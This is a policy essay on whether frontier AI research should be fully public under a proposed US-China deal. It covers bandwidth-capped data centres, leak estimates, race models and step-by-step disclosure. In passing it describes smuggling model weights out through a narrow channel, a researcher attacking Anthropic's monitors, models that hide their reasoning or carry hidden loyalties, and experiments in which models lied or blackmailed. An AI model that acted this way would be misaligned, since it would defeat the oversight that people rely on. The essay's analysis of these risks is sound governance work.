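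American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure each company's machines recorded their activity in the two internal databases. Each government would still regulate its own companies, but could see what the other country's companies were doing and object to it.

Suppose a university researcher in Toronto suspects that a company's new training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. She could ask an AI inside the site to search the internal database and write a short report. She could also buy computing time there and run her own experiment on a partly trained version of the model, as the company's staff could. Neither she nor the staff would see the model's weights.

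Her results would leave through a channel that carries only about one megabyte a second, and she would have to bid for this capacity in an auction run by the site. The site would also copy everything that left into the public database, so she would pay for the transfer and everyone else could read the results for free.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario's example of how this could affect regulation. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results on models that learn on the job from relatively little data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice, and a frantic discussion begins, although the company hasn't built a product.

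### What the narrow channel can protect

A large model's weights might take up two terabytes. At one megabyte a second, sending them off the site would take about 23 days. A thief would have to win the auction for the whole channel throughout that time, and everything sent would appear in the public database.

*Introducing Plan A* says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, which would be true if the thief could use only about 0.3% of the channel, perhaps by hiding the weights in other people's reports. A thief who could use the whole channel would need about three weeks, or about six days if they could compress the weights to a quarter of their size.

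A one-megabyte description of an algorithm, about 170,000 words of plain text, would leave in one second. Most new methods can be described in far fewer words. The limit therefore protects large things, such as weights, huge datasets and big collections of training tasks, but not ideas. The plan assumes that the public will learn almost all algorithms immediately.

Other dangerous information also takes up little space. The methods for attacking encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December could probably have left such a site within seconds, so someone would have to recognise the danger and move the files to the opaque database before anyone asked for them. The same is true of the training settings that the plan would hide, which may be only a few numbers.

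The cap also restricts what the public can read, because the channel could carry only about 86 gigabytes a day. If the AI agents on a campus wrote a terabyte of text a day, less than a tenth of it could leave uncompressed. Under "total" transparency, people could therefore request almost anything but could not receive everything. Much of the public record would be material that someone had thought worth paying for.

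The cap also does not apply to the link between the two kinds of data centre, which has to be fast because companies must send whole models across it. An attacker could try to steal the weights from an inference data centre instead, so the design also depends on checking that only genuine answers leave it.

### How much would leak

The plan estimates what share of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects under each regime. The last column shows what this could mean in practice. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed falls to about one-eighth in two years.

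| | Estimated share that leaks | Illustrative two-year gain for a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.0 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 2.7 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.3 times |

If research were fully transparent, for example, a covert project would get 67% of three halvings in the computing power it needs, or about two halvings, so it would need about a quarter as much as before. This assumes that the leaked share applies evenly to the halvings and that the project could use everything it learned.

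The estimates assume that some kinds of progress spread more easily than others. A new architecture or a better way to adjust the weights is easy to describe, so it would spread quickly once public. A huge dataset is much harder to move, so the plan's estimate is that only about two-thirds of progress would leak even if the research were open. Under filtered transparency, the main leak would be methods that researchers remember and take with them. By these figures, closing the public database would reduce the share of progress that leaks by 20 percentage points, and confining the researchers as well would reduce it by another 33.

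The project's members call these very rough guesses, say they aren't security experts, and invite experts to make their own forecasts. They especially want to know how quickly the methods would leak, which a single percentage can't show. A method that leaks after five years helps a covert project much less than one that leaks the next day.

How much leaks also depends on how much there is to discover. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team said that algorithms would spread to covert projects but computing power wouldn't. In the scenario, companies therefore improve their models mainly by using more chips, while the two governments heavily limit progress in algorithms.

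### Open weights and fully open projects

Some developers already release a great deal without any treaty requiring it. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights, which would stay private under total research transparency. A company that publishes weights can still keep most of its research private.

Fully open projects release the weights, the training data and the code. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does this for its OLMo models and also publishes versions saved during training. Its search tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word, so users can check whether the model was repeating text from its training data. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, another fully open model.

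Both projects worked on a much smaller scale than the leading companies. Training took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations for the largest Apertus model and about 10^24 for the largest OLMo 2 model, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below California's. The projects show that a developer can open the whole training process, but they don't show that a company would do so with a model that had cost it billions of dollars.

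| | What comes out | Who sees it | How soon | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Ball's measures | New capabilities, training principles and redacted safety cases | The public | New capabilities when the company first observes them | Outside critics, with help from employees who report problems |
| Algorithmic security | Finished weights, sent only to guarded data centres | Auditors see the research; customers can use the models | Auditors during research, customers at release | US and Chinese auditors |
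| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports | The public; auditors see much more | Once both governments approve | US and Chinese auditors |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and results | Everyone | Almost immediately, on request | Auditors check the records; anyone can analyse them |
| Open weights | The finished model | Everyone | At release | Anyone can test its behaviour |
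| Fully open project | Weights, data and code | Everyone | Usually at release | Anyone with enough computing power can repeat parts of the training |

Experts can learn some of a developer's methods from a model's weights, but very little about the work that led to them. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Someone who downloaded V3 could measure its abilities precisely but couldn't tell how many failed attempts came before it.

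Released weights also reveal little about a company's unreleased models. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and said it had trained the model with help from Behemoth, a much larger unreleased model that was still in training. Anyone could examine Maverick, but the public knew about Behemoth because Meta chose to mention it.

People also can't learn from a model's weights what test result would have stopped its release, or whether managers overruled a worried employee. A fully open project reveals more about how its developers built the model, but they can still leave out abandoned experiments and internal arguments.

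Total research transparency would expose abandoned experiments and unreleased models, because the site would record all the work done on its chips. It would reveal less about a company's decisions. For example, the public database might show that nobody had run a promised safety test, but not that two executives had privately agreed to skip it.

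## Whether full openness is better than step-by-step disclosure

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency, but its proposed deal between the United States and China could work without it, because each government only has to see enough to know that the other is keeping its word. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends the idea against a critic who works on policy at Google DeepMind. In the comments, a member of the project's team wrote that total research transparency was not a "load bearing part" of the plan. The question is therefore whether publishing nearly everything would improve decisions enough to justify the information it gives away, or whether governments would do better to strengthen today's disclosure rules one at a time.

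### Letting outsiders see the raw evidence

Under the deal, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build yet and which training methods to ban. If a company wanted to use a new architecture that learns from less data but is also easier to inspect, officials would have to weigh faster progress against greater safety. The people who know most about both would be the company's own staff. If the experiments were public, any university could publish its own analysis, and a judge reviewing a ban would not have to rely only on the regulator's word.

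Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a reason to think that outsiders help safety more than performance. A team that overrates its model's abilities soon finds out, because the model fails at its tasks, but a team may not learn that it has overrated its model's safety until something goes badly wrong. Outsiders also have less to gain from a more capable product, so they may put more of their effort into safety.

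Officials could also get outside advice by showing the evidence in confidence to academics and to rival companies, which would be quick to point out a competitor's recklessness. The project replies that governments would then have to pick the right experts, and that rivals are biased against any rule that would bind the whole industry. These are good reasons not to let agencies or companies choose the experts, but they don't show that everyone has to see the evidence. A well-chosen panel would probably provide most of the benefit of full openness.

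### Questions nobody thought to ask

A panel can still miss things if it has to say in advance what it needs. Cotra's July essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how this problem arose in METR's report on four AI companies. The team first had to work out the structure of its argument about risk, then write questions that were obviously connected to misalignment. For example, it asked whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have suggested better questions. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of asking for the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the companies' answers before METR saw them.

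Confidentiality also meant that, for months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. The researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitors hid the progress of the exercise from his manager for three weeks. When METR could talk to a wider range of experts, those experts raised many considerations that the team had missed.

Better access would solve much of this without publication. An embedded assessor, like those METR now has at Anthropic, can ask open-ended questions and follow up on an odd remark made in casual conversation. Cotra is enthusiastic about this kind of access. She expects a more limited regime built on outside audits, because full openness would mean forcing some of the most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. But METR's embedded staff can't discuss what they see with their colleagues, or ask the world's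 best expert when they find something strange in a field they don't know well. This is the most convincing argument for full openness, because the people who write the access rules can't foresee which expert will be needed.

### Shared algorithms and the race

The project also argues that openness would slow the race between companies. Companies hurry to find new algorithms because a secret one gives its owner an advantage, which would disappear if every discovery became public immediately. A company would then have little reason to develop models that reason in unreadable form, since its rivals would benefit too. Under filtered transparency, it could keep the method to itself and would therefore have a reason to persuade the government that the method was safer than it looked.

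A simple model gives some reason to doubt that full openness is better. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions, but capability matters more as µ grows.

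The last variable is enmity, e. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, µ is 2, and e is 1. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 1, so there is no disaster.
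- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75 and a 25% chance of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one has nothing to lose and would drop all its precautions to win. The stronger team can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between them. That is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

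Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, ignorance is always the safest state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a newer model in which each country either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Uncertainty may discourage racing in that model too. A confident front-runner might race, but doubt about whether superintelligence is possible leaves neither side certain of winning.

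However, AI companies can't return to ignorance. They already know a good deal about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because they sell their models and publish test scores. The realistic comparison is therefore between private and public knowledge (the last two columns), and which is safer depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. When they are less hostile, public knowledge can be safer.

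Sharing algorithms narrows the gap between rivals, whereas sharing test scores only shows them how large it is. If sharing algorithms shrank the gap in the example from 0.3 to 0.1 and the teams stayed just as hostile, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. But teams should also mind losing less if the loser can use the winner's methods. If enmity (e) fell to 0.1 as well, Δ/e would be 1 and the leader could take full precautions. In the model, then, sharing algorithms makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the leader's advantage.

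Bostrom worried mainly that openness would shrink the leading developer's lead. A developer that needs another six months to make a finished system safe can take that time if it is a year ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, it may have to choose between releasing the system before it is safe and letting a less careful rival go first. It also couldn't adopt a safety measure that slowed its model without falling behind. The more competitors there are near the frontier, the more likely one of them will release a system without taking these precautions.

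Neither analysis assumes the conditions of the proposed deal, under which regulators would limit everyone's progress and inspectors would check the chips. If those limits worked, a careful company wouldn't need a lead in order to pause, and sharing algorithms would remove one reason to cheat. Without such a deal, publishing every algorithm would mostly take away the lead that lets a careful company slow down. The argument about racing therefore supports full openness as part of a verified agreement, but not as a policy that one country could adopt alone.

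Even under the deal, companies would have some incentive to search for better algorithms. Bostrom points out that companies profit from ideas they can't keep secret, because copying takes time and because an idea may raise the value of something else they own. In AI, that is usually chips, and the company with the most chips would gain the most from a better public algorithm. Governments would therefore have to limit computing power too.

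### Whether many readers would catch a cheat

A company planning to break the rules can't foresee every analysis that outsiders might run on its records. Cotra adds that when the records are public, the rules don't have to cover every case in advance. Many companies say they intend to avoid putting "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, because that pressure could teach the models to hide their thoughts. Nobody has defined how much is too much, and several companies have trained on this reasoning by accident. If researchers at rival companies could see the training records, they could object as soon as a company went too far.

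Public records wouldn't reveal work on undeclared chips, and a larger audience would raise more false alarms. If 1,000 groups each ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest company would face about ten false accusations. The accusers would have to publish their evidence too, so other groups could often refute a bad accusation before officials had to deal with it. At monitored sites, the public would probably catch more problems than a few overworked auditors could.

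### Hidden loyalties and concentrated power

A company could secretly train a model to favour the company's owners, or a government could order it to. As armies and ministries come to rely on AI, that might help a small group seize power. Publishing the whole training process would leave evidence of such training. Auditors working in private might be too busy to notice a hidden political bias, or might have the same bias themselves.

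But the design would hide much of what people would need to check. In its response to Krier, the project argued that training code and data are easier to audit than weights. One commenter disagreed, saying that more of today's techniques for examining a model need only the weights. Another thought access to the weights would become more important as companies relied more on reinforcement learning. A member of the project then acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the opaque database, which only AI systems could search in full.

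People looking for a hidden loyalty would have the weights, the code and some of the data, but they would have to trust an AI's account of the rest. They could also run experiments on the model to see whom it favoured. Full openness would make a hidden loyalty riskier to plant but wouldn't remove the threat, although the project says it would basically "kill" it.

Shared algorithms would also help more companies and countries reach the frontier, so none could easily dominate. Krier thinks the project worries too much about companies and too little about states, which he says have enabled more of history's horrors. The deal would put monitoring devices on data centres' networks and let governments shut down most of the computing power used for training. Krier thinks these measures are good at detecting a breach but do little to prevent governments from abusing them.

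The project answers that an American president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block its products with export controls. Public records would at least let everyone else see what the government sees. Another commenter objected that a government using those powers loses political support and might lose in court. A permanent monitoring system would make intervention easier, which is a real drawback. In a democracy, the records would also give courts and opposition parties evidence they now lack. It is much less clear that the records would restrain the Chinese government, and the project's reply to Krier doesn't resolve that doubt.

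### What full openness would give away

Anyone developing AI covertly would learn more under total research transparency than under filtered transparency. The project's main answer is to reduce the number of discoveries that could leak. Krier objects that forced disclosure would destroy the incentive to make discoveries. The project agrees but calls this "a feature, not a bug", because nobody can make people forget an algorithm once it has been found.

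The plan is consistent, but it may not work. Bostrom concluded that forced openness could either slow research or speed it up. Companies would earn less from new ideas, but they would waste less effort rediscovering one another's ideas and could build on them sooner. If the second effect were larger, openness would accelerate the research that the plan is meant to slow. Regulators would then have to enforce the slowdown themselves.

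The project points out that a criminal group needs far less computing power to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model than to train a new one from published code. Total research transparency therefore carries less risk of misuse than releasing the same model's weights. But many older models' weights are already public, and better training methods could make some of those models more dangerous. A hostile government could also afford to train its own model.

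Total research transparency would give up much of the United States' lead over China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains that rivals hesitate to cooperate even on safety research because it might advance dangerous capabilities, help the other side more or expose sensitive technology. Total transparency could do all three. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports one argument that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject a deal that kept it permanently behind. Another commenter added that the United States would insist on staying ahead. Publishing the algorithms could be part of a US offer to China in return for limits on chips, but it would be a very large concession.

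Companies might also avoid research that could embarrass them. If a lab had to publish every experiment in which its model lied or blackmailed someone, its managers might stop approving such experiments. The project lists this among the drawbacks of its proposal. Outsiders could partly make up for the lost research by running the experiments themselves, but a company's staff would still often know best where to look.

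The most serious objection is that a country couldn't take back what it had disclosed. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors individually give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed, each country would still have its chips and weights, but the algorithms would be public everywhere. The race would resume between competitors who were closer together and no longer bound by any limits. Bostrom's analysis suggests that openness is most dangerous under these conditions.

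More evidence also wouldn't settle every dispute. When the Chinese company in the scenario makes progress on models that learn on the job, everyone sees the results and starts arguing about whether to allow the research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving such disagreements. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, thinks that people working on alignment with AI's help would probably converge on wrong answers. The plan acknowledges a similar risk in one of its alternative scenarios, where governments approve flawed safety cases. Openness would let more people spot such flaws, but officials could still ignore them.

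### The case for smaller steps

Governments can start on smaller steps now, and to some extent they have. Krier observes that companies, academics and nonprofits are already developing many of the mechanisms the plan relies on, including safety cases, outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. He favours the trial and error that societies have always used, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. The writer Ramez Naam calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism but supports more transparency and third-party audits. The weaker measures have a practical advantage because it is hard to imagine Naam and the plan's proponents agreeing on anything much stronger.

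Step-by-step disclosure also lets legislators learn from experience with each rule. Krier argues similarly that people know far more about today's models than they could have learned by stopping at GPT-2 and reasoning about AI in the abstract. A disclosure law written in 2023 would probably have barely covered AI agents doing research inside companies. A government can drop a quarterly report it finds useless, or ask for more information if the figures are alarming.

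Bostrom's analysis suggests an order for these steps, because he judges each kind of openness separately.

| What a developer opens | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
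| Scientific ideas and source code | Less costly early on, but risky close to advanced AI |

Companies could therefore publish their safety methods, and explain who can stop a release, well before anyone decides whether to open the algorithms. But a developer can withdraw this kind of openness. Bostrom notes that a reversible policy isn't a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, so it will do little to reassure a rival who fears being left behind.

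People who want full openness mostly support the smaller steps too. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo advises people who work on policy to pursue the project's list of incremental measures. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, thinks even a partial or badly executed version of the plan would be useful and could lead to a better one. The disagreement is mainly about whether the smaller steps will achieve enough in time.

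### Could the first steps become the last?

There are good reasons to worry that weak disclosure rules, adopted as a first step, will stay weak. Congress took decades to tighten the confidentiality rules for chemicals, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers. Companies can also point to a weak rule as proof that the problem is under control.

However, disclosure rules can grow stronger fairly quickly when another state can pass a stricter law or when officials have the power to strengthen existing rules. Illinois adopted an audit requirement less than a year after California enacted a law without one, and New York's new office can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

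Step-by-step measures may still be too slow. Mowshowitz notes that Plan A predicts AI progress will take off around 2030 if nobody intervenes, and Illinois's audit requirement starts only in 2028, so legislators might have time for one more round of improvements. Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that regulating "a little more" or reacting to events won't be enough, partly because people need to know what they are aiming for. That is a good reason to state the end goal now, but not to publish every algorithm first.

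Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't could agree in advance that certain events, such as unemployment above 25%, would make them much more open to a slowdown. Each side would sign because it expected to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since AI developers have already crossed many supposed red lines.

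A trigger for disclosure would be easier to enforce than a trigger for a pause, because a legislature could put it in a statute. For example, the law could require a company to admit embedded assessors and publish how it divides its computing power once AI agents use more than half of its research computing power. To stop the requirement, opponents would have to repeal it rather than just block a new bill. The trigger would have to use figures that a regulator could check, because companies would otherwise have a reason to report a figure just below the threshold.

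### Which beliefs favour each side

Buterin thinks the two camps disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress and how much it will change. Someone who expects AI to develop like earlier technologies, over many decades, has little reason to destroy valuable trade secrets and should prefer smaller steps. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years needs a policy that works before then. But expecting superintelligence soon isn't enough reason to prefer full openness to filtered transparency or a complete halt.

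The choice between full openness and step-by-step disclosure depends partly on whether a covert project could use what is published. Published algorithms would be of little use to a secret project if building superintelligence takes vast numbers of chips and governments can find nearly all of them. But if a new method could work on modest hardware, publishing it would be reckless, because inspectors could not count all the computers able to run it. One commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks that with millions of expert-level AIs at work, superintelligence would arrive within a few years, long before 2040. If so, there is a risk that a covert project would need to hide its work for only a short time.

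The choice also depends on how much one trusts regulators. Filtered transparency works well if auditors are numerous, independent and hard to intimidate. Anyone who expects auditors to defer to the companies, or to a government that wants the same secrets kept, has a strong reason to want the public to see the evidence directly. But distrust of governments is not a clear argument for full openness, because the system that publishes the records would itself depend on American and Chinese monitoring devices in every major data centre.
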